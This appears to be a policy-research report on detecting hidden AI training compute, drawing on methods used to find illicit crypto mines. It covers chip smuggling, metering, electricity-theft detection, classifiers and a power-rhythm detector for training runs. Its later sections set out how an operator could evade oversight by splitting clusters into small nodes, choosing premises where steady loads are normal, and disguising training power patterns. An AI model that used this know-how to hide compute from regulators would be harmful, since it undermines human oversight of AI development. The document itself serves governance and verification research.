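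Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggling of AI chips into China in two ways. The first method starts from the cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up to allow for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is a guess of between 10 and 80 per cent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

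C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, used six months of government records and trade data to tally diverted chips. It says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume" (C4ADS, 2026).

### Adding up models and contributions

Researchers can estimate training compute individually for models that companies have released. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. Rahman uses Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5.

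If a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, the rule of thumb gives a good estimate. Otherwise, an outsider can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. Developers seldom publish that fraction. Assuming 30 per cent when the chips achieved 45 per cent makes the estimate a third too low, which could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

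Adding up such estimates doesn't give a total, because released models account for very little of the world's AI compute. At full speed, 16 million H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about ten minutes and match the estimate for GPT-5 in little more than an hour. Most AI compute goes to experiments, serving users and other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving its products. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would be too small to notice in any of these figures.

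Open training networks come closest to mining, because their participants want credit for their work and the organisers keep records. However, Covenant-72B's blockchain records show who submitted updates but do not prove how much hardware produced them. Organisers can calculate the compute for the whole run, but it is small by industry standards. The chips running worldwide could perform all of the run's operations in about 30 seconds at full speed. Even a complete tally of the open networks would omit developers with a reason to hide.

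### Asking companies and metering data centres

Governments can require developers to report their compute. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers supply. None has an independent technical way to check the figures or to discover that a developer has left out a training run.

Cloud companies have better records, because they charge customers by the hour for each chip. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. This could work well within a single provider, but a customer can divide its work between providers, and cloud bills do not cover chips that a developer owns.

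A meter inside every chip that counted its operations would come closer to a hashrate for AI. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them too weak to rely on if a chip's owner wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Electricity is easier to measure than compute, and the US Energy Information Administration is planning mandatory surveys that could eventually show how much data centres use. Converting that figure into compute would be difficult, as converting hashrate into electricity is, because the answer depends on the mix of machines.

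That mix can change quickly. OpenAI has disclosed that it had about 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was equivalent to 103,000, 386,000 and then about 1.7 million H100s. The power needed per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.9 to 1.1 kilowatts in two years. Someone who measured the 1.9 GW and applied the 2023 rate would have estimated just under a million H100-equivalents, little more than half of Epoch's figure.

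A survey also covers only the operators on its list. At these rates, a site with 16 H100-equivalents would draw roughly 17 to 31 kilowatts, and its owner would have no reason to call it a data centre.

### Subtracting the known chips from the total

A regulator could combine these sources to look for hidden chips, subtracting the chips it could account for from the number sold and investigating the remainder. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on small sites uses 544 H100-equivalents for about two years. That is 0.003 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

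If the estimate of chips sold is wrong by 3 per cent, the remainder is wrong by 600,000, even if the regulator knows exactly where the other chips are. That is enough for about 1,100 such runs. The same calculation for other sizes of run in the simulation gives:

| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20 million | Runs that fit within a 3 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.0002% | 18,750 |
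| 10^25 FLOP | 544 | 0.003% | 1,100 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, estimated) | 1,616 | 0.008% | 370 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 9,850 | 0.05% | 60 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 75,296 | 0.4% | 8 |

The regulator's count of the chips it can account for will also have an error. If that error is 3 per cent too, and independent of the first, the two combine to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 per cent, which makes the remainder uncertain by about 850,000 H100-equivalents. If this is a standard error, a hidden stock would need to be about twice as large, or 1.7 million, to stand out clearly. That is as much as OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025. To notice a single run of 544 chips, the regulator would need both counts to be accurate to better than one part in 37,000.

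Three per cent is also optimistic. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its figures on who owns AI chips because it had not properly subtracted Nvidia chips owned by the cloud company Oracle from those of unnamed owners. According to its *Changelog*, the mistake had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent. That is more than the hardware for 1,800 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Estimates for individual users also have wide ranges. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 1.8 to 4.8 million for China.

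The two sides of the subtraction also aren't independent in the public data. Epoch AI starts from its estimate of sales and divides those chips between owners, so any chip it can't assign goes into the "Other" category. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. The remaining 29 per cent, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, universities, governments and others. Almost all of it is presumably lawful, and a regulator would have to check the owners one at a time.

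Subtraction works better when someone has counted actual chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, which is too large to be a rounding error, though it does not prove that the chips went to China. A gap of 544 would be only 0.4 per cent of the imports. To find a gap that small, Nvidia would have to match individual chips against its delivery records, which would require a register of the kind Rahman recommends.

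## How do utilities and police find hidden mining sites?

Utilities find mining machines by metering the electricity that enters a street and subtracting what the customers there use. Even a modest gap is noticeable at that scale, and a typical recent Bitcoin machine creates a large, constant one because it draws about 3.3 kilowatts day and night. The same kind of subtraction with world totals cannot reveal a few hundred AI chips. Most known mining sites were found because their operators stole electricity. Miners who pay their bills are harder to find, and raids reveal little about them.

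### Electricity that nobody pays for

Electricity travels from a substation to a district along a line called a feeder, and transformers then lower the voltage for a street or a building. The wires and transformers always lose some of it as heat, and engineers can estimate this technical loss. Non-technical loss is the electricity that a utility supplies but cannot bill, mostly because of theft or meter tampering:

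non-technical loss = electricity supplied − sum of customers' meter readings − technical loss

*A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) describes how utilities detect unmetered power use. They put a reference meter on the line that supplies a group of customers and record its reading at the same moment as the customers' meters. If the reference reading exceeds the customers' total by more than a set limit, someone in the area is probably drawing power without a meter. The method requires every customer to have a smart meter, and all the meters' clocks must agree.

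Suppose a transformer supplies 100 homes that together use 50 kilowatts, and someone runs ten mining machines there on stolen power. The transformer now delivers 83 kilowatts plus losses while the homes' meters record only 50, and inspectors have only 100 homes to check. On a feeder supplying 5 megawatts, the same theft is less than 1 per cent of the total, and a small error in the estimated technical loss would hide it. Detection therefore depends on how far down the network the utility has placed its reference meters.

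A mine that steals electricity is harder to detect where other people are also stealing a lot of it. *The Detection of Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Electrical Distribution Systems* (Ömer Gül, Istanbul Technical University, 2021) gives the example of Dicle, the Turkish distribution company with the highest losses, at 64 per cent. Dicle spent $5 million on equipment to reduce its losses, and people who were stealing electricity destroyed all of it. Most of the electricity supplied in such an area already goes unbilled, so a mine adds little to the gap. Gül also reports that miners in Türkiye have run machines on illegal electricity from state irrigation facilities.

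Once a utility finds that electricity is missing in an area, it needs to find the customer responsible. If a tampered meter records a fixed fraction of the true use, the area's missing electricity rises and falls with that customer's readings. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that searches for this correlation and also uses clustering to pick out unusual load profiles. The paper reports good results on Irish smart-meter data. The method was designed for theft in general, and the correlation technique works less well for mining, because a machine that draws constant power has little variation to match.

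Some miners have tampered with their meters. In a village in Bashkortostan, a Russian republic, a miner altered a meter so that it read 86.5 per cent too low, according to the newspaper *Respublika Bashkortostan*. The utility put its loss over five months at more than 1.3 million roubles.

Grid companies in Dagestan, where Russia has banned mining since January 2025, tried a method that doesn't depend on meters. *Russian Power Engineers Develop New Solutions to Hunt Illegal Crypto Miners* describes how they tested it in two villages where residents had complained about frequent power cuts. The companies had internet providers and mobile operators briefly disconnect the villages, because miners need a connection to work. The load on the local grid fell by 3.2 megawatts. The engineers concluded that about 900 machines were running there, or one for every 3.6 kilowatts, in villages with fewer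 than 900 families.

This test picks up every miner, whether or not they pay for their electricity, but it gives only a total for two villages, not addresses, and it cuts off everyone else's power too. *Russian Power Engineers Develop New Solutions to Hunt Illegal Crypto Miners* (cryptonewz.pages.dev) reports that the engineers also admit miners are getting harder to find, because many keep their machines in farm buildings or vehicles.

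### Customers who use too much, too steadily

When the machines run through a working meter, no electricity is missing, so the utility has to examine the customer's load profile, the pattern of electricity use over time. Most households use more in the morning and evening and much less at night. A mining machine draws the same power at all hours and uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours a month. The Thai Examiner estimates that the average Thai household pays about 750 baht a month for electricity, which buys about 190 kilowatt-hours at 4 baht each. One machine therefore uses about as much as a dozen Thai homes.

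Shakoor considers home miners with a single machine easy to find, because their electricity use jumps compared with the same period a year earlier. Utilities also compare customers with others of the same kind, which Gül calls the most common method. Inspectors look more closely at customers whose use is far above normal for their type of business.

The Chinese patent *Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium* describes how a utility can detect mining by its steady power use. The utility selects customers whose average daily use over a number of days exceeds a threshold set for mining, then flags those whose use fluctuates less than a preset amount. For customers linked to a power plant, the utility also compares how much power the plant generates with how much it sends to the grid. A large difference could reveal a mine that takes power directly from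 the plant.

A steady load isn't proof of mining, since cold stores and ordinary data centres also run around the clock, and not all miners have one. Majumder and Aravena (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, studied large mining companies in Texas, some of which use as much as 700 megawatts, and found that their short-term consumption depended mainly on electricity prices and temperature. A search for steady loads would miss companies like these, though they are too large to hide anyway.

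Comparing a site's electricity use with its past use can miss a factory or farm that already used a lot of power and now mines instead of doing its usual work, because its total use may hardly change. Comparing the site with similar businesses can also miss a miner who has taken over a building where heavy use is normal.

Some miners pay for their electricity, but at a rate meant for households. Saidzhon Tavarov of South Ural State University told www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, that miners sign up as households and then connect equipment drawing up to 200 kilowatts, enough for about 60 machines. His group developed a method that forecasts a household's electricity use from its altitude, income, appliances and the weather, and built it into a smart meter that can warn the supplier. After a trial in nine cities, he says the method forecasts the electricity use of residential buildings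 with 98 per cent accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure what share of miners it finds. A home drawing 200 kilowatts is easy to notice without a precise forecast, so the method would be most useful for finding homes with one or two machines.

Smart meters typically send a reading every 15 to 30 minutes, so a utility can check for theft almost immediately. *EnThM* (2026) compares each customer's readings with their own running average and flags patterns that would be unlikely in honest use. The method performed well on benchmark data, but the readings would not change if a miner bypassed the meter before switching on the machines.

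### The electrical signature of a mining machine

Equipment that uses a normal amount of electricity might still draw it in an unusual way. Mains current ideally rises and falls in a smooth wave, 50 times a second in most countries. Computer power supplies draw it in uneven pulses, which add faster waves, called harmonics, at multiples of that rate. Gül measured the harmonics that data centres produce on the neutral wire and proposed that utilities monitor customers' supplies for the same pattern. Dindar and Gül (2022) later published the idea in a journal article, *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches*. Hamidreza Amiri, who works for the electricity distributor in Iran's Mazandaran province, developed a similar method for use there (*Practical Methods for Detecting Illegal Miners Extracting Crypto-currencies in Distribution Networks*).

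Shakoor doubts that this works well in practice. Other large devices produce similar harmonics, and the patterns of many customers merge on a shared line. To tell customers apart, a utility would need suitable measuring equipment at each one. Even then, harmonics can at best show that a building contains a lot of computing equipment, because ordinary servers and mining machines use the same kind of power supply.

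### How well do classifiers work?

Researchers have also trained software to recognise miners from several measurements at once. Much of this work comes from Iran, where electricity is very cheap and illegal mining has contributed to power cuts. In *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, Amiri and Askari (2022) used data from the distribution company of Markazi province. Their program looks for patterns that often occur together in a customer's data and sorts customers by how frequently each appears. They report better accuracy than the company's existing systems, but warn that, according to several Iranian companies, many normal customers look very much like miners.

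*Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025) used readings taken every 15 minutes from 58 customers of the same company, 41 of whom had mining machines. The readings covered the power each customer drew and the power factor, which measures how much of the current does useful work. The researchers then added features from dynamic mode decomposition, which breaks a series of readings into a few simple patterns, each with its own rhythm and rate of growth or decay.

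| Method | Meter readings only | With the added features |
|---|---|---|
| Software sorts customers into two groups without knowing which are miners | 62% | 74% |
| Software learns from customers already labelled as miners or non-miners | 79% | 85% |

These results are less impressive than they look because 41 of the 58 customers were miners, so calling every customer a miner would be right 71 per cent of the time. The best result without labels is about two correct answers better than that. The 85 per cent is a real improvement, but with so few customers, a handful of cases could change it considerably. In the tests without labels, the added features also increased the number of honest customers mistaken for miners.

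Real customer lists contain far fewer miners, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose 100 of a utility's 100,000 customers are mining, and a classifier correctly identifies 85 per cent of both miners and non-miners. It would flag 85 miners and 14,985 non-miners, or about 176 non-miners for each miner. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of non-miners, it would still flag about 12 of them for each miner. Shakoor reports that classifiers of this kind often mistake water pumps and electric heaters for mining machines.

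A utility can reduce false alarms by running the classifier only where electricity is unaccounted for. On a street of 100 customers with one thief, 15 false alarms would be manageable. But this does not help find miners who pay for their electricity, because all of their use is accounted for.

### Heat, noise and people

A 3.3-kilowatt mining machine turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its fans run constantly. In May 2021 West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, expecting a cannabis farm. People had been visiting at different times of day, the building had a lot of wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a strong heat source. Police instead found about 100 mining machines running on stolen electricity. Indoor cannabis farms produce similar signs because they need strong lamps and ventilation, and they often run on stolen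 electricity too.

Noise is less reliable. Shakoor says that heat and sound detection often fail with modern, quieter equipment, and operators can insulate a room. The Thai Examiner reports that in July 2026 police entered an apparently abandoned building in Pathum Thani, north of Bangkok, and found soundproofed walls that let out only a faint sound like a ventilation fan.

Police and utilities also rely on tips from the public. The Russian grid company Rosseti Centre and Volga Region has an anonymous telephone line for reporting electricity theft, according to the trade site RusCable, and an Iranian distribution company asks citizens to report suspected mining by telephone or text message. Landlords are another source. After police seized 75 machines in Teluk Intan, Malaysia, the district police chief advised owners to check their tenants' backgrounds and monitor how their property is used,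 Malay Mail reports. He also warned that illegal connections can cause fires, which may bring emergency services to a site. Investigators can also screen internet addresses for signs of mining.

These methods don't help if the person who discovers a mine doesn't report it. Investigators say the deputy head of a local electricity network in Russia's Vladimir region discovered that a miner was stealing power. He allegedly took between 15,000 and 25,000 roubles a month from September 2025 to July 2026 to ignore the theft, and the mine kept running, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Владимирский майнер тайно похитил 1 миллион киловатт электричества*.

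Gül notes that many countries allow searches of private property only with strong evidence. Meter data and other outside signs are therefore useful mainly as grounds for a search, which is usually the only way to confirm that a customer is mining.

### What the raids found

Recent cases range from a flat-sized mine to one using several megawatts. The power figures below assume 3.3 kilowatts per machine.

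| Site | Machines | Approximate power | Time before discovery | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samut Sakhon, Thailand | About 1,900 | 6.3 MW | Over a year | Unusual consumption noticed by the utility |
| Alborz province, Iran | 362 | 1.2 MW | Unknown | Monitoring by the utility |
| Solontsy, Krasnoyarsk, Russia | 150 | 500 kW | About six months | Joint inspection by the utility and police |
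| Petushki district, Vladimir, Russia | 86 | 280 kW | At least ten months | Joint operation by the utility and police |
| Johor, Malaysia (four premises) | 71 | 230 kW | About a month | Intelligence from police and the utility |
| Pathum Thani, Thailand | 18 | 60 kW | Over two years | A monthly bill of 35.62 baht |

A mine's size seems to have little to do with how long it lasts. The largest, which Thai authorities uncovered in July 2026 in Operation Silent Volt, ran for more than a year. Its operators had connected it directly to a 22-kilovolt line, so almost none of its electricity passed through a meter. Engineers at the Provincial Electricity Authority noticed unusual consumption at several warehouses and alerted investigators, who raided seven locations. The authority's governor said a legitimate mine with about 2,000 machines would pay around 22 million baht a month, while the warehouses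 had paid between 10,000 and 25,000. Comparing the electricity supplied to the line with its customers' bills should have revealed a gap that large within a month or two. The delay suggests that nobody was regularly making the comparison or acting on the result.

A mine in Pathum Thani, by contrast, had a monthly bill of only 35.62 baht, which buys about nine kilowatt-hours. That is far too little to run a mine but normal for a building that looks abandoned. The Thai Examiner reports that the figure stood out to investigators, but police believe the illegal power connection had been in place for more than two years.

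The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, reported that the Iranian mine was hidden inside an industrial unit and used unauthorised gas and illegally obtained electricity. Factories are the hardest customers to tell apart from miners by total use.

### Checking the reported losses

Police and utilities usually report the value of the stolen electricity, which can be checked against the number of machines and how long they ran. In Johor, police found 71 machines when they raided three houses and a shop-house on 22 and 23 July 2026. Malay Mail reported that the utility estimated its losses at RM67,502.30 over about a month. At 3.3 kilowatts each, the machines would draw 234 kilowatts and use about 169,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. The estimated loss works out to RM0.40 per kilowatt-hour, slightly below Malaysia's average tariff of about RM0.45. The reported figures are therefore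 consistent with 71 machines running almost constantly for nearly a month.

The police also estimated that the group could make RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month in profit. If so, paying for the electricity would have taken between two-thirds and five-sixths of that profit, which helps explain why so many small mines steal power.

The Thai figures for Silent Volt are also consistent with each other. At the governor's rate of about 11,000 baht per machine per month, 1,900 machines would take a little over 13 months to use the 280 million baht of electricity that investigators say was missing.

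The Russian figures are less consistent. In the Krasnoyarsk case, RusCable reports 150 units of equipment in a hangar, a tampered meter and a loss of about 5,000 megawatt-hours over roughly half a year. A loss that large would require 7.6 kilowatts per unit, more than twice what a typical machine draws. Either the units were larger than ordinary machines or the utility's estimate is too high.

An overestimate is plausible because Russian utilities calculate unmetered use by formula and charge a punitive multiple of the cost, as Rosseti Centre and Volga Region explains in its account of the Vladimir case. The reported loss there was 8.7 million roubles for a million kilowatt-hours, or 8.7 roubles per kilowatt-hour, while the Krasnoyarsk figures work out at 3.6. Losses in money are therefore a poor measure of how much electricity miners took, especially when comparing countries.

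National totals have similar problems but can give a rough idea of how long mines operate. Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026 and made 629 arrests, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid and one arrest for every five raids. The energy ministry has linked about $1.1 billion of losses over five years to some 14,000 illegal sites, or roughly $79,000 per site. At the Johor price, 25 machines would use about $70,000 of electricity in a year. If the average site was as large as the average raided one, it ran for a little over a year.

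Johor's totals suggest a shorter time. Police there raided 16 premises between January 2025 and June 2026, seized 158 machines and put the losses at nearly RM1 million. At RM0.40 per kilowatt-hour, the machines would have run for about six months on average. These estimates are crude, since sites differ in size and utilities may calculate losses differently, but they suggest that a month, as in the July case, is unusually quick.

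### Miners who pay their bills

The Malaysian campaign targets electricity theft rather than mining itself. Police investigated the Johor and Teluk Intan cases under a law on mischief and a section of the Electricity Supply Act on interfering with electrical installations. If a miner there pays for the electricity, the utility has no loss to investigate. The Russian cases above are also prosecutions for fraud or theft. Figures from such raids can show that many miners steal, but not what proportion do, because the police are mostly looking for thieves.

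The figures also omit undetected sites. The 14,000 sites in Malaysia outnumber the raids by more than four to one, and even that total includes only sites that somebody has linked to losses. Average survival times are biased in the same way, because they exclude mines that run for years without discovery or close before anyone notices.

Investigators have found miners who paid for their electricity, though usually where mining is banned or electricity is heavily subsidised. The 41 miners in Simorgh and colleagues' data are the best documented. The distribution company had readings of their machines' electricity use, so the miners were probably paying for at least part of it, at Iran's very low prices. Shakoor says such customers are easier to identify than those who bypass the meter, if the mine uses a lot of electricity compared with their normal use.

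Kuwait forbids mining, and in 2025, during a shortage of generating capacity, the authorities raided homes in the Wafra area. The electricity ministry said that some homes there were using up to 20 times the normal amount, and that the area's consumption fell by more than half after the raids. Subsidised electricity in Kuwait is cheap enough for miners to profit without tampering with a meter. The Russian miners on household contracts also pay for their electricity, but at a price reserved for homes.

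In a few cases, the miner's employer paid for the electricity. Gül mentions a manager whom a Dutch company dismissed for secretly mining in its server room, and scientists whom Russia arrested for mining on computers at a nuclear weapons facility. Such cases are a matter for the employer, since a utility would have little chance of noticing electricity that ran through a legitimate meter at a site where heavy use was expected.

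Most of the miners whom utilities have caught despite paying for their electricity were using far more than is usual for their type of connection. A miner who rents a small industrial unit, signs a commercial contract for 60 kilowatts and pays the ordinary price would not stand out in this way. The Pathum Thani mine used about 60 kilowatts, and with a paid commercial contract it would have looked much like a cold store or a small bakery running around the clock.

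## Would electricity monitoring find hidden AI training sites?

A hidden AI training site would probably resemble a mining operation that rents a small industrial unit and pays its electricity bill, and it could use even less electricity. Rahman argues that a large cluster split into nodes below the monitoring limit would be "undetectable by thermal and electrical means". He gives no calculation for this and leaves electricity monitoring out of his ratings of possible countermeasures. The record of mining raids can be used to test his claim.

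### How much power a small node draws

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The server drew 1.9 kilowatts when idle. While training a language model with 13 billion parameters, it drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts and at most 8.4, compared with the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, added public data from other H100 servers and found that even demanding training averaged no more than 76 per cent of the rating. Most of the load comes from the chips, each of which draws up to 700 watts according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). The rest goes to processors, memory and fans.

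Two such servers hold 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI proposal would allow outside monitored facilities. They would draw about 16 kilowatts, or 19 with a PUE of 1.2. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, or 21 kilowatts for every 16. A reasonable round figure is therefore 20 kilowatts, about as much as six modern ASIC miners draw.

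Police and utilities have found mines not much larger than this. The Pathum Thani mine drew about three times as much, and the sites that Johor police raided between January 2025 and June 2026 averaged ten machines, or 33 kilowatts. A utility can easily measure a load of 20 kilowatts, so Rahman's claim is too strong as a statement about what is physically detectable. But most of those miners were caught because they were stealing electricity.

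A node's power draw also depends on its chips. Rahman's cheapest way to match the compute of Llama 3.1 405B uses nodes of 50 older A100 chips, which have about the same computing power as 16 H100s. At roughly 370 watts each under full load, the chips alone would draw 18.5 kilowatts. Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that continues, a node with the same computing power would need about 8 kilowatts in two years, less than three mining machines draw.

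A larger training run would not make any single site easier to notice. In Rahman's simulation, a 10^25 FLOP run takes 34 nodes. Together they would draw 680 kilowatts, as much as a medium-sized illegal mine, but each address would draw only 20 kilowatts.

### What is left when the operator pays the bill

A developer of a forbidden model would have little reason to steal electricity. Over two years, a 20-kilowatt node would use about 350,000 kilowatt-hours, costing $35,000 at $0.10 each. That would add only about 4 per cent to the cost of the node's hardware, which is about $800,000 in Rahman's simulation. By contrast, paying for electricity would have taken most of the Johor miners' profit.

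If the operator pays for its electricity, the utility has no theft to detect, but it can still compare the customer's consumption with that of similar customers. This would work well for a node in a house, because 20 kilowatts is about what 16 homes use, by the household average implied in Kryś and colleagues' figures. Kuwait's electricity ministry found home miners from differences of that size. The same load would be ordinary in a commercial unit.

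A search for steady loads would flag many lawful businesses. Besides cold stores and ordinary data centres, these include telephone exchanges, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, hospitals, hotels and factories that run continuously, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Detection methods weaken as sites shrink, and the paper concludes that a site with 100 H100-equivalents, drawing about 100 kilowatts, has no distinctive electrical signature and could blend in among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States. That figure is based on a count of buildings by size, so far fewer probably have a steady load, but even 1 per cent of them would be tens of thousands. A 16-H100 node would be about a sixth the size of the site the paper considered.

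Heat is no more useful for a search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Large data centres have conspicuous cooling equipment, whereas a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and uses the same type of air-conditioning unit as 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. A police drone detected heat from the Sandwell mine, but the mine would have given off about 16 times as much heat as a node, and officers were already interested in the building. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must also be placed near a site that is already suspected.

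Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that searches start to fail for sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. An agency would need a detection threshold about 600 times lower to find a node at the MIRI limit.

### Screening a million businesses

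Suppose that 100 hidden nodes are spread among a country's million business customers, and that a program screening meter data flags 99 per cent of the nodes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other businesses. It would find 99 nodes and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. The same result follows from a general rule:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

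Before an alarm, the odds that a given business is hiding a node are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by 99, raising them to 1 to 101.

These assumptions are generous. At the 85 per cent accuracy of Simorgh and colleagues' best classifier, the screening would raise almost 1,800 false alarms for each node it found. Repeating the screening would not help much, because a cold store that triggers an alarm this month will do the same next month.

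A regulator could reduce false alarms by using other information. The utility knows each customer's tariff class and often its line of business, which would explain many flat loads. Company registers show who owns the business and how long it has existed. Chip records, where they exist, show whether the owner has bought AI accelerators. The table applies these filters in turn, with invented but plausible success rates.

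| Filter | Nodes kept / other businesses kept | Nodes left | Other businesses left | False alarms per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat load | 99% / 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| Tariff class and line of business | 90% / 10% | 89 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Ownership | 80% / 20% | 71 | 200 | 3 |
| Chip records | 50% / 1% | 36 | 2 | 0.06 |

After the first three filters, inspectors would have to visit about 270 businesses to find 71 nodes, which is practical. But each filter would also miss some nodes, especially those of the developers who matter most. Smuggled chips do not appear in an honest buyer's records, and a developer who expects a search can choose premises where a flat load is normal. The filters would also overlap, so the real odds would improve less than the table suggests. For example, checking who owns a company may add little if its line of business already explains a flat load. With a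 complete chip register, a regulator could go straight to the listed addresses and use electricity data mainly to check that the chips were running there.

A government that took the problem seriously might be able to check even the unfiltered list. Twenty-three inspectors, each making two visits every working day, could check all 10,098 flagged businesses in a year. The legal obstacle is greater, because an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 would rarely justify a search. Inspectors would need a right to enter without specific suspicion, as in the short-notice inspections that Rahman recommends.

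A regulator may not need to find every node. Rahman thinks that physically inspecting even one could produce evidence that exposes the others. If each of the 34 nodes in a 10^25 run had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95^34, or about 83 per cent. For the two nodes of a 10^24 run, it would be about 10 per cent. This calculation is optimistic, because a developer would probably disguise all the nodes in the same way, and a method that missed one would tend to miss the rest. It still suggests that electricity monitoring is more useful against large dispersed runs than the size of each site implies.

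### Telling training from other computing

Finding a room full of accelerators does not show that anyone is training a forbidden model there. If 1 per cent of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners were installed in rooms of sixteen, about 3,600 lawful rooms would draw as much power as a hidden node.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a way to recognise training from the rhythm of a site's power draw. In ordinary synchronous training, chips calculate for a fraction of a second, then use less power while they exchange results. In a large cluster all the chips do this together, so the site's consumption rises and falls about once a second. Chips answering users' requests produce no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

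The training rhythm drifts as chips heat up or one slow component delays the others, so a test that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists use to search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a path from frame to frame that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around:

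score = (total strength along the path − penalty for each change of frequency) / number of frames

A recording counts as training if its score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run would trigger a false alarm.

The researchers tested the method on simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility. In each simulation, either a large training run or a service answering requests used 90 per cent of the AI load, with several small training jobs in the background. The method detected every large training run when the rhythm of its power use drifted moderately, and 96 per cent at the largest drift. A conventional fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift.

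The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A smart meter that reports every 15 to 30 minutes is 1,800 to 3,600 times too slow.

### Detecting an operator who tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knows exactly how the detector works and tries to disguise the training run. They tested eight approaches, which changed the timing of the work, the shape of the power draw or the mix of jobs behind the meter. The method still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute recordings in 43 of 46 settings. The only approach that hid most recordings was making the training steps extremely uneven, which hid 73 per cent in its strongest version.

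Since a large training run lasts for weeks or months, the researchers also combined evidence from successive recordings over a day. They set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent for the day, and 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large run triggered an alarm. Against the strongest disguise, the method detected 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent after a day. A weaker disguise evaded detection for no more than six hours. Longer observation would not detect every run, because in 25 of the 200 runs with the strongest disguise the evidence did not build up at all. The study covers only one day, so it cannot show how false alarms would accumulate at a real facility over several weeks.

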